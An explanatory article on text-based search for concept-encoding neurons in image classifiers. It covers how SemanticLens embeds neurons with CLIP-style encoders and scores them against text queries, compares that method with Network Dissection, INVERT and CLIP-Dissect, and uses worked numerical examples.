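# Searching the Neurons of an Image Classifier by Text

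## What does it mean for a neuron in an image classifier to encode a concept?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ox" or "steel drum". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on pictures that people have already labelled sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. It adjusts the weights to use whatever separates the classes in those pictures, including features nobody wanted the network to use. If many of the ox photographs came from one stock agency, for example, the agency's watermark helps to predict "ox" much as the horns do. An engineer who suspects this would like to know which units inside the network respond to watermarks. But the network has thousands of unnamed units, and inspecting them by eye is slow and would have to be repeated for each new suspicion.

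Several methods now let a user type a word such as "watermark" and get back a ranking of units. One of them is SemanticLens. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe its text search as a way to find "neurons encoding specific concepts". People who use the word "encode" can mean quite different things by it.

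### From a picture to one number per neuron

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which is a convenient example. It is usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network receives a picture as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers before it. Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, across the grid, and each filter produces one number at every position. The grid of numbers that a single filter produces is called a channel. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, while later filters combine those responses to detect textures, parts and whole objects.

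The layers of ResNet-50 fall into four stages. The first ends in 256 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, the second in 512 on 28 × 28, the third in 1,024 on 14 × 14 and the fourth in 2,048 on 7 × 7. Later stages therefore carry less detail about where something is but can respond to a greater variety of things. At the end of each stage, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value with zero, so the values run from zero upwards and a large value is a strong response. Dreyer and colleagues take values from their ResNets at these four points, which gives 3,840 channels to search in a ResNet-50.

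Strictly speaking, each position in a channel is a separate neuron that shares its weights with the channel's other positions. Researchers usually count the whole channel as one neuron because a single filter computes all of it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note this broader use in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. A channel in the last stage produces 49 values per picture, and pooling takes their average or maximum to give the neuron a single activation.

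Choosing between the average and the maximum can change which image ranks higher. Suppose a watermark covers three of an image's 49 cells, and a channel has a value of 10 in each of those cells and zero elsewhere. The average is 30/49, or about 0.61. If the same channel has a value of 0.7 in every cell of a second image, of rippled water, that image averages 0.7 and ranks above the first. By the maximum, the watermarked image ranks higher, with 10 against 0.7. Dreyer and colleagues use the average by default and also experiment with the maximum.

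After the fourth stage, ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 channels over its grid, producing 2,048 numbers. Its last layer computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of these numbers, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging a fourth-stage neuron's responses over the grid therefore gives exactly the number that the classifier uses. In the earlier stages, pooling is the investigator's simplification, because the next layer receives the whole grid, including where the response occurred.

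People can also search things other than neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any quantity that takes one value per input as a "unit", including weighted combinations of neurons. "Component" is a handy word for this wider class.

### Three claims in one verb

"This neuron encodes watermarks" can mean that the neuron fires on watermarks, that it fires on watermarks and little else, or that the classifier uses the neuron as evidence of a watermark when it assigns a class. The first two are claims about which images go with high activations, and anyone with a set of images can check them by counting. The third is a claim about cause and effect inside the network.

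A neuron can fire on most images of a concept without distinguishing that concept from others. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are watermarked, and that a neuron counts as firing when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. It fires on 90 of the watermarked photographs and on 1,710 others, which show shop signs, book covers and number plates. The neuron therefore fires on 90 per cent of the watermarked photographs, but only 5 per cent of the photographs it fires on are watermarked, because it responds to lettering of any kind. Later layers may well use it, for example to raise the score of "book jacket", but the classifier cannot use it as evidence of watermarks in particular, because a watermark and a shop sign have the same effect on it.

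A second imagined neuron fires on 90 of the watermarked photographs and on 10 others. Both rates are now 90 per cent, and a person looking through its pictures would readily call it a watermark neuron. But if it is in the fourth stage and the last layer gives it the same weight for all 1,000 classes, a watermark adds the same amount to every score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities do not change. This neuron therefore satisfies the first two claims but not the third.

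Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made the same distinction for language models. Their observational test checks whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to a concept. Their intervention test replaces the neuron's value with the one it takes on a different input and checks whether the output changes to match. They reserve "encoded" for what the first test can establish and "used" for what the second can. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, trace this distinction through neuroscience and philosophy, where some researchers call any state that carries information about the world a representation, while others also require that the state play a causal role in behaviour.

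*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the gap as a formal proposition that a property can be recoverable from a network's internal state even though changing that property's value makes no difference to the classifier's output. This proposition concerns the whole classifier rather than a single neuron. In the imagined example, the last layer ignores the watermark neuron, but other neurons may respond to watermarks too, and some of those may have substantial weights for "ox". Showing that the classifier makes no use of this neuron therefore doesn't show that it makes no use of watermarks, which is what the engineer wanted to know about.

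The second claim has its own weakness, because it depends on the probing dataset, the set of images that an investigator runs through the network to see what activates each neuron. Suppose the 10 stray photographs above all show chain-link fences, and someone adds 500 more photographs of chain-link fences that also activate the neuron. The share of watermarks among its activating images drops from 90 per cent to 15, even though the network hasn't changed.

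Activations alone cannot establish whether such a neuron mistakes fences for watermarks or correctly detects fine repeated lines. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three requirements for a pattern of activity to represent a property: it correlates with the property, the model uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent the property. A neuron can misrepresent something only if the rest of the network relies on it, so the question about fences has no answer for a neuron that the last layer ignores. This is the strictest available reading of "encode", and ranking neurons by the pictures that activate them is not enough to show that a neuron meets it.

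The three claims also aren't ordered so that each includes the one before. A classifier can use a neuron as evidence of watermarks even though the neuron fires on plenty of other things, if later layers combine it with neurons that distinguish the cases. A neuron can even carry information about watermarks by not firing. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows how this can happen. If a neuron has a positive connection from something that detects grass and a negative one from something that detects watermarks, it will fire on grass without a watermark. Later layers could make good use of that, even though the pictures that activate the neuron most would show lawns with no watermarks.

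Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) follow a common explanation, that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons. What counts as unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI found a neuron in one of its models that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. These could be described as three concepts or as one loose concept.

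A concept is spurious for a class if it tends to appear with that class in the training data but isn't part of what defines it, as with palm trees and oxen in ImageNet. The same concept can be legitimate evidence for another class. Dreyer and colleagues point out that wheels are fair evidence of a sports car but poor evidence of an ox.

### Searching, labelling and the need for a dictionary

A table could have a row for every neuron, a column for every concept, and a score in each cell for how well the two match. Searching means starting with a concept and finding the neurons that score highest in its column, as the engineer with the watermark problem does. Someone who wants an inventory of everything a classifier has learned is instead labelling, which means finding the highest-scoring concept in each neuron's row.

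Searching and labelling use the same scores but can give different results. Suppose one neuron scores 0.30 for "watermark" and 0.35 for "lettering", and another scores 0.20 and 0.10. A search for "watermark" returns the first neuron, but labelling calls that neuron "lettering". Both results are correct. Some neuron always scores highest for a search term, so unless the investigator sets a minimum score, a search returns a neuron even when the classifier hasn't learned the concept. A network can also represent a concept without having a single neuron for it. OpenAI found that its model could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but searched for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one.

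Filling in the table requires a way to compare a neuron with a word. An ordinary classifier doesn't provide one, because its only link to language is its list of class names, which may not include "watermark". The methods here use a second model, an image-text encoder, to connect neurons with words. The best known of these encoders is CLIP, which is also the model with the Spider-Man neuron. Here CLIP is a tool for the comparison, and the neurons being searched belong to the classifier.

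CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. The step adjusts both networks so that the vectors of real pairs become more similar and those of wrong pairs less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion possible pairings. *Generative Models* (2026) explains the objective through the grid of similarities, in which each row is a multiple-choice question about which of the N texts belongs to an image, and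 each column is a question about which of the N images belongs to a text.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result ranges from −1, when x and y point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

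Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose a cropped photograph of an agency's stamp has the vector (3, 4), the word "watermark" has (4, 3) and the word "dog" has (4, −3). All three have length 5, so the cosine between the photograph and "watermark" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the cosine between the photograph and "dog" is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. Doubling the photograph's vector to (6, 8) changes neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction. These values are for comparing candidates with one another, so 0.96 is not the probability that the photograph shows a watermark.

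Because the encoder was trained on free text from the web, it can place words that are not on any classifier's list of classes. How well it places "watermark" depends on how often its training texts mention such things, and people who caption a photo of a dog mostly describe the dog and leave out the watermark. The classifier under study had no part in this training, but whatever the encoder places close together, rightly or wrongly, will affect which of the classifier's neurons a query returns.

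## How does a text query find a neuron?

SemanticLens gives every neuron a vector in the encoder's space, so a neuron can be matched with a word by comparing their vectors. To compute a neuron's vector, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate the neuron most, crop each one to the part that the neuron responded to, encode the crops and average the results. To search, they encode the text, correct for what all prompts have in common, and rank the neurons by cosine similarity. The classifier never processes any text, and it passes the encoder only the image crops, not its weights or activations.

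### Choosing the pictures that stand for a neuron

The classifier first processes every image in the probing dataset, and the program records the pooled activation of each neuron on each image. With the 3,840 neurons of a ResNet-50 and the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, that makes 192 million activations. For each neuron, SemanticLens keeps only the images with the highest values:

top images of neuron k = the m images x in the probing dataset with the largest aₖ(x)

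Here aₖ(x) is the pooled activation of neuron k on image x, and m is 30 by default. Thirty images are 0.06 per cent of the 50,000, and the neuron's response to the rest has no effect on the search. If a neuron fires most strongly on watermarks and slightly less strongly on all other lettering, its 30 images may all show watermarks.

Some researchers instead synthesise pictures by adjusting the pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. Dreyer and colleagues prefer real photographs because synthetic pictures often look unlike anything in the training data.

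Taking the highest activations makes sense after a ReLU, which leaves no negative values. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, turns each tile into a vector called a token, and mixes information between the tokens from layer to layer. But its last layer computes the class scores from values that haven't passed through a ReLU, so they can be negative. Suppose a neuron reaches 8 on watermarked photographs and −8 on photographs of snow, and the last layer gives it a weight of 0.5 for "ox". A watermark then raises the score for "ox" by 4 and snow lowers it by 4, but the 30 highest activations would all come from watermarked photographs.

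Dreyer and colleagues therefore enter each such neuron twice, once with the images that give its most positive activations and once with those that give its most negative ones. A layer of 400 neurons becomes 800 searchable entries, each with its own vector, and a search for "snow" can return the negative entry of the neuron above. A second entry would be of little use after a ReLU, because the images on which a neuron outputs zero may have nothing else in common.

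### Cropping to what the neuron responded to

A photograph usually shows many things besides the one that activates the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of one neuron for noses and another for eyes. Both respond strongly to photographs of faces, so their top images may be nearly the same, and encoding the whole photographs would give them nearly the same vector. Cropping makes the vectors differ, because one set of crops shows noses and the other shows eyes.

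SemanticLens uses Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to find where to crop. CRP divides the neuron's activation among the units of the previous layer, according to how much each one contributed. It then divides each share among the units one layer further back, and continues until every pixel has a share, called its attribution. The attributions form a heatmap of the image. For a channel of a convolutional layer, CRP starts from the single grid position where the channel's value is largest.

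The program smooths this heatmap with a blur 51 pixels wide, then crops the image to keep every pixel whose attribution is above 1 per cent of the peak. Because this threshold is low and the blur spreads the attribution outwards, the crop around an agency's stamp will usually include some of the scene behind it.

By default, an image makes the top 30 by its average activation over the grid, but the heatmap used to crop it starts from the single position with the highest activation. This probably does little harm when the neuron responds to a texture, since one patch of rippled water looks much like another. It could matter more for a neuron that responds to a whole scene, because the crop may leave out part of what put the image in the top 30.

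CRP was not available for vision transformers when Dreyer and colleagues wrote the paper, so they use a cruder heatmap for these models. A transformer that cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels has a grid of 14 × 14 tiles, and each neuron has one value per tile. Stretching this grid of values to the size of the image produces the heatmap. It shows the tiles where the neuron was active, but the cause of the activation may lie elsewhere because earlier layers have mixed information between tiles.

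The concept examples in the paper's figures also have a dark mask over the pixels below 2 per cent of the peak attribution. Dreyer and colleagues encode the crops without this mask, since partly blacked-out photographs may differ from the encoder's training images. A person who checks a result by eye therefore sees slightly different images from the ones that were encoded.

### From thirty crops to one vector

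The image half of the encoder, F, turns each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors is the neuron's semantic embedding:

vₖ = (F(c₁) + F(c₂) + … + F(cₘ)) / m

where c₁ to cₘ are the crops of neuron k. Averaging helps because the leftover background differs from crop to crop while the concept recurs. Imagine an encoder with two dimensions, one for watermarks and one for the setting, with positive values for beaches and negative values for streets. A watermark on a beach has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a watermark on a street has (0.8, −0.6). Each has a cosine of 0.8 with (1, 0), the direction for watermarks alone. Their average is (0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with it. If both watermarks had been on beaches, the average would have stayed at (0.8, 0.6), and the neuron would have turned up in searches for beaches too.

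The average weights all 30 crops equally, however much their activations differ. Dreyer and colleagues leave the median and an activation-weighted average to future work. They chose 30 examples because the embeddings had stabilized by that number in their ImageNet experiments. A single average suits a neuron with one concept much better than a polysemantic one.

The encoder has to suit the pictures and the vocabulary. For ImageNet classifiers, Dreyer and colleagues use MobileCLIP, a relative of CLIP that is light enough for phones. For a skin-lesion classifier, they switch to WhyLesionCLIP, which was trained on images of skin lesions. A specialized encoder helps because medical queries can use phrases that seldom appear in web captions. *SemanticLens*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed the method, gives the example of asking whether a network associates a "blue-whitish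 veil" with melanoma.

### Encoding the query

The text half of the encoder, G, produces the query vector. It encodes a whole string, so "watermark" and "a watermark" have different vectors even though they mean the same thing to the person searching. To reduce the effect of wording, SemanticLens puts the search term into several prompt templates and averages the vectors. The default templates turn "watermark" into four strings:

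- "watermark"
- "watermark-like"
- "a watermark"
- "an image of a close up of watermark"

The longest of these describes roughly the kind of picture that cropping produces. With T templates, the query vector for a term w is

q = (G(t₁(w)) + … + G(t_T(w))) / T

where t₁(w) is the first template with the term filled in. The choice of templates isn't fixed. Dreyer and colleagues leave out "watermark-like" and its equivalents in their search examples, and they use only two templates when they examine the class "ox". Templates made their labels more accurate on average, but they also give all queries some wording in common.

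The null vector, n, measures that common part. It comes from the same templates with the search term left out, such as "a" or "an image of a close up of". One template consists only of the search term, so it becomes an empty string, which the encoder still turns into a vector.

### Subtracting what all prompts share

The alignment score of neuron k is its similarity to the query minus its similarity to the null vector:

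alignment score = cos(q, vₖ) − cos(n, vₖ)

The neuron with the highest score is the best match, and sorting all the neurons by score gives the ranking.

An encoder with three dimensions is enough to show what the subtraction does. Let the first dimension stand for watermarks, the second for foliage and the third for whatever all prompts share. (The dimensions of a real encoder have no such tidy meanings.) The query vector for "watermark" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the null vector is (0, 0, 1). All the vectors here have length 1, so each cosine is simply the sum of the products of matching entries. For a neuron A with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), the similarity to the query is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the similarity to the null vector is 0.8. Its alignment score is therefore 0.16. The same arithmetic for three other neurons gives these results:

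| Neuron | Embedding | Similarity to query | Similarity to null vector | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| B | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| D | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Raw similarity ranks the neurons B, A, C, D. The alignment score moves D from last to first, giving D, B, A, C.

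Neuron C's embedding nearly coincides with the null vector, and most of its similarity to "watermark" comes from the part that all prompts share. A search for "bicycle" with the same templates would also give it a high raw similarity. Without the subtraction, a few neurons like C could appear near the top of many searches. The subtraction also gives the score a meaningful zero, which a raw cosine lacks. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) use the same score to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units out of many. They note that the score is negative when the empty prompt fits the pictures better than the label does.

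Subtracting similarity to the null vector can rank an exact match below a weaker one. Neuron B's embedding is the query vector itself, yet B ranks below D. Both have 0.8 in the watermark dimension. The rest of B's vector is the shared part and the rest of D's is foliage, and the subtraction penalises only the shared part. For vectors of length 1, the alignment score equals (q − n) · vₖ, so the highest-scoring embedding points along q − n, here (0.8, 0, −0.4). A drop in a neuron's similarity to the null vector therefore raises its score as much as an equal rise in its similarity to the query.

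An empty template can also have its own meaning. The words "an image of a close up of" still describe a close-up, so subtracting their vector can lower the scores of neurons whose crops look like close-ups, even when someone is searching for "close-up".

The correction affects searching more than labelling. When SemanticLens labels a neuron, it subtracts the same number, cos(n, vₖ), from the score of every candidate label. This can push the best label below a minimum score but can't change which label is best. In a search, the number differs from neuron to neuron and can reorder the whole list, as in the table. An experiment that compares only the best labels therefore can't show whether the subtraction, as the paper defines it, improves a search.

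Real alignment scores are far smaller than 0.64. When Dreyer and colleagues label neurons, they discard scores below 0.025 in one analysis and below 0.01 in another. Scores are small partly because the query and the null vector come from similar strings and so tend to point in similar directions. If the cosine between them is 0.9, for example, no neuron can score above about 0.45, and only a neuron pointing exactly along q − n would reach that. A score of 0.03 can therefore be a usable match. However, the formula does not determine which cutoff is right, or whether either would suit a different encoder or set of templates.

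### What a new query costs

Most of the computation happens before a user enters a query. For a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's validation set, the classifier first processes 50,000 images. The program then computes a heatmap for each neuron's 30 top images, or 3,840 × 30 = 115,200 heatmaps in total, and the encoder processes the same number of crops. This produces a table of 3,840 vectors, one per neuron, which holds about two million numbers if the encoder is 512-dimensional.

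For each new search term, the encoder processes a few short strings and the program computes 3,840 cosines, which takes about two million multiplications. An ordinary laptop can do that in well under a second. The similarity of each neuron to the null vector doesn't depend on the search term, so the program can compute it once for each set of templates.

Other changes take more work. Replacing the encoder leaves each neuron's crops the same, but the new encoder has to process all of them again. Retraining the classifier or changing the probing dataset requires starting from the beginning.

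Neurons from different layers can share one ranking because their embeddings lie in the encoder's space, not the classifier's. Dreyer and colleagues search all four stages of a ResNet-50 together, with queries such as "Bokeh Effect", "Bioluminescence" and "Hamburg", none of which is an ImageNet class. They also search six classifiers of different designs for "human face", using the same query vector for all six but a separate table of neurons for each.

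The query can also be an image. The encoder can turn a photograph of a person into a query vector just as it can the word "person", and Dreyer and colleagues describe both kinds of search. An image query is useful when a user has found a strange artefact in some photographs and doesn't know what to call it. Because one photograph shows many things, a user can average the vectors of several photographs to strengthen what they have in common. Photographs of various green objects, for instance, would make a query for green. A user can also average the vectors of phrases, such as "a photo of a green car" and "a photo of a green wall".

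A mixed query averages text and image vectors. If a user has two photographs of an agency's stamp, adding the word "watermark" could move the query away from whatever else the photographs share. The null vector is less obvious for an image query than for a text query, because an image has no template to leave empty. Where one is available, the paper's formula subtracts a null vector that represents things such as background objects. Text and image queries should have separate score cutoffs, because a neuron's embedding is an average of image vectors. An image query therefore compares images with images, whereas CLIP's training compared images only with texts.

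### The open-source package

Dreyer and colleagues have released the method as a Python package called semanticlens. Its documentation links to a browser demonstration where users can search the neurons of several vision models.

In the package, a component visualizer finds the top images of each neuron, and an object called the Lens holds the encoder and runs the searches. According to the SemanticLens reference pages, the function compute_concept_db returns a separate vector for every example of every neuron. The user averages these to get one embedding per neuron, then passes the embeddings to text_probing or image_probing along with a query. Both functions return each neuron's similarity to the query, and the user can sort the neurons by this value. If image_probing receives several images, it averages their vectors into one query. The package has no function for queries that mix text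 and images, so the user has to encode the parts and average their vectors.

SemanticLens' *Quickstart* prepares a ResNet-50 for searching in a few dozen lines of code. It loads the same image collection twice because the classifier and the encoder need images in different formats. It finds the top images in the classifier's copy, then passes the encoder the images at the same positions in the other copy. It also saves the results to disk so that later sessions can skip the computation.

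A user who keeps the settings of this example and the defaults of the search function doesn't get quite the procedure in the paper:

| Step | Paper | Quickstart settings and package defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Images per neuron | 30 | 20 |
| What the encoder receives | Crops | Whole images |
| Encoder | MobileCLIP-S2 | MobileCLIP-S1 |
| Prompt templates | Several | None |
| Null vector | Similarity to it subtracted | Not used |

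The SemanticLens package has two component visualizers, and the difference in cropping comes from which one is used. The example uses the one that selects images by activation and returns them whole, so the neurons for noses and eyes could again end up with nearly the same vector. The other visualizer uses CRP, and its default display function both crops and masks the images, whereas the paper's procedure encodes crops without masks.

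For vision transformers, the package includes pooling functions that first take the absolute value of each activation. They put strongly positive and strongly negative responses in one list, so the neuron that responds to watermarks and snow in opposite directions would get an average of the two. Keeping them apart, as in the paper, requires two lists.

The SemanticLens reference pages list the encoders that come with the package: MobileCLIP in both sizes, SigLIP 2, and any model from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP-style encoders. Users can add others by supplying functions that encode images and text.

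The missing null vector matters most for the ranking. The function text_probing uses one only if the user supplies templates, and otherwise returns the raw cosine. In the worked example, a user who typed "watermark" and kept the default settings would get the neurons in the order B, A, C, D.

Even with templates, the documented calculation differs from the paper's. The package subtracts the null vector from the query vector, then takes a single cosine, cos(q − n, vₖ). In the example, q − n has a length of about 0.89, so this divides each alignment score by 0.89. The scores become 0.72 for D, 0.45 for B, 0.18 for A and −0.18 for C, and the order stays the same. The two rankings always agree if q and n have the same length. If one is longer, it carries more weight in the package's subtraction, and the rankings can differ. The scale changes in either case, so a cutoff from the paper, such as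 0.025, doesn't apply to the package's scores.

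## What other ways are there to match a name to a neuron?

Like SemanticLens, any method that scores neurons against concepts fills in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. A user can therefore search the columns even if the method's developers only wanted to label neurons. Many of these methods keep only the best label in each row, though, and that isn't enough for a search. Suppose a method gives two neurons these scores:

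| Neuron | "wheel" | "cart" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If we keep only each neuron's best label, a search for "wheel" will find neuron 2 and miss neuron 1, which scores twice as high as neuron 2 for "wheel" but is labeled "cart".

Searching requires scores that are on the same scale for every neuron, but a method designed for labelling can ignore differences in scale. Multiplying both of neuron 2's scores by ten would leave its label unchanged, but it would move neuron 2 to the top of the search for "wheel", with a score of 0.50 against 0.10.

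### Overlap with marked regions

One way to score how well a name fits a neuron is to check whether the neuron responds in the part of the image where the concept appears. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

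For each channel, the program finds the threshold that the channel's values exceed at only 0.5 per cent of all grid positions in the dataset. It then stretches the channel's grid to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. The score compares these pixels, Mₖ(x), with the pixels labelled as the concept, L_c(x). It is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

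The sums run over the images x. Suppose a channel is active on 40,000 pixels, wheels cover 30,000, and 10,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 60,000 pixels, so the IoU is 10,000/60,000, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If a channel passes this test for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU.

The size of a concept limits its score. Broden assigns one of 11 colours to every pixel, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent of the pixels, whereas each channel is active on only about 0.5 per cent. A channel active only on that colour would therefore have an IoU of about 0.5/9, or 0.055, while a channel that exactly matched a much smaller concept could score 1. It is therefore hard to compare one channel's scores for different concepts (a row), but the limit is about the same for every channel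 when comparing their scores for one concept (a column). In this respect the score suits searching better than labelling, which it was designed for.

The larger obstacle to searching is that somebody must already have marked the concept in the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, a network that takes an image and a list of words and assigns to each pixel the word that fits it best. The user can supply several lists, such as one for bird species and another for body parts. Each pixel can have only one word from each list, but it can have both a species and a body part.

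Their labels can combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". The program searches for the combination with the highest IoU. It also divides each channel's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and labels each range separately. SemanticLens, by contrast, uses only a neuron's 30 top images.

A user can add a word to the list of concepts at any time, but the segmentation model then has to redraw the regions for every word in the list. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, a channel seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list didn't include that concept, and the channel's best label was "trade name". After they added the missing concepts, the program found a label with a higher IoU.

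Being able to use any images matters as much as being able to use any words. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier on an existing hand-labelled collection of general scenes, "pool table" was one of the best-matching concepts. A segmentation model let them use bird photographs instead. The model makes mistakes, though, and often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin say such models need to get better at recognizing patterns. A faint watermark across a whole photograph would probably be difficult for them.

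### Separating images that show the concept from the rest

Marking regions is unnecessary if the score uses only one activation per image. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced a method called INVERT, which needs to know only whether each image shows the concept. It pairs every image that shows the concept with every image that doesn't, and counts how often the neuron's activation is higher for the one that does:

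AUC(k, c) = (number of pairs with aₖ(x) < aₖ(y)) / (number of pairs)

Here y shows the concept and x doesn't. AUC stands for "area under the curve", which is another way to compute the same number. With 50 watermarked photographs and 49,950 others, there are about 2.5 million pairs. A neuron with an AUC of 0.9 has a higher activation for the watermarked photograph in nine pairs out of ten. Chance would give 0.5.

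AUC depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, so a neuron doesn't score higher just because its activations are generally large. This makes AUC suitable for comparing neurons. An engineer who has collected 50 watermarked photographs could rank every neuron this way without an image-text encoder or a text query. Because AUC takes all the images into account, it can also find neurons that watermarks suppress, which would score well below 0.5. Some low scores would be misleading, though, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A neuron that outputs zero for most images can score below 0.5 even if it has nothing to do with watermarks.

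A neuron can have a high AUC for a concept even when most of the images that activate it don't show that concept. The imagined lettering neuron fires on 90 of 100 watermarked photographs and 1,710 of 9,900 others. If watermarks and shop signs activate it equally strongly, its AUC for "watermark" is about 0.86, although only 5 per cent of the photographs it fires on have a watermark. The AUC is high because the neuron doesn't fire on most of the photographs without one.

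In their main experiments, Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images with the 1,000 class names and 473 broader categories, such as "truck". The label with the highest AUC was usually a single narrow class. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" scored 0.96. Among labels covering at least 1 per cent of the images, the best was a combination based on "public transport" and "motor vehicle", which scored 0.82. Someone searching a list of best labels for "motor vehicle" could therefore miss this neuron, but would see its score in the "motor vehicle" column.

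INVERT also tests whether a neuron's activations for the concept differ from its other activations by more than chance would explain. Passing this test is less reassuring in a search than for a single label, because a search tests many neurons. If none of a ResNet-50's 3,840 neurons were related to the concept, about 192 would still pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Letting CLIP judge the images

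*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP encodes both, and the program takes the dot product of each image vector with each word vector to get a matrix of similarities, with a row for each image and a column for each word. The program also runs the classifier on the same images and records each neuron's average activation on each one. It then compares a neuron's activations across the images with each word's column of similarities.

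Oikarinen and Weng tried taking the cosine between the two lists, but it worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Their preferred score is called SoftWPMI, for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It first turns each image's similarities into probabilities, by multiplying them by 10 and applying a softmax over the word list. The result, p(t|x), is the probability that CLIP would give to the word t if it had to choose one word from the list for image x. The score of neuron k for word t is then

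score(k, t) = Σ log(1 + w(x) × (p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t)

The sum runs over the 100 images that activate the neuron most. The weight w(x) falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and reflects how likely the image is to be a true example of what the neuron detects. An image that certainly shows t adds log 1 = 0. An image that certainly doesn't show t adds log 0.002 ≈ −6.2 if it is the top image, and log 0.03 ≈ −3.5 if it is the hundredth. If the weights were exactly 1, a single such image would make the sum minus infinity. With weights below 1, a word can remain a possible match even if a few of the images don't show it.

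The last term, log p(t), penalises words that fit the top images of many neurons. To get p(t), the program computes the sum for every neuron in the layer, converts each sum back into a probability and averages them. Because p(t) is the same for every neuron in a layer, it can change a neuron's label but not the order of a search within that layer. The null vector in SemanticLens has the opposite effect.

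The softmax in CLIP-Dissect partly serves the same purpose as the null vector. If an image is unusually close to all text, the softmax cancels the part of the similarity that all the words share. However, it also makes a word's score depend on the rest of the word list. Adding "logo" to the list lowers the probability of "watermark". If "watermark" were the only word on the list, its probability would be 1 for every image, and every neuron would have the same score. To search for one word, the user therefore needs a good list of alternatives.

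CLIP-Dissect encodes whole images, so it has the same difficulty with noses and eyes as SemanticLens would without cropping. Oikarinen and Weng say their method's main limitation is that it lacks information about where in an image a neuron responds. But it can sometimes name a concept that none of the images show. When they labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier using images without dogs, they still got the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons. With no positive examples, the IoU would be zero and the AUC would be undefined.

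People could already search neurons by concept, using CLIP-Dissect's labels, a year before the SemanticLens preprint. Battikha, Luo and Pandya built a website during a summer project at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and described it in *Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect* (January 2024). Users could browse a network's layers and neurons, or enter a concept to find neurons for it. A search that looks only at each neuron's best label also has the problem with "wheel" and "cart", but ranking all the neurons by their scores avoids it.

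### Generating images of the concept

One can generate images of a concept with an image generator, instead of looking for photographs, and see which neurons respond. This suits searching well, because the classifier computes the activations of all its neurons in a single pass over each image. Five images of watermarks would be enough to score every neuron for that concept, though perhaps not very accurately.

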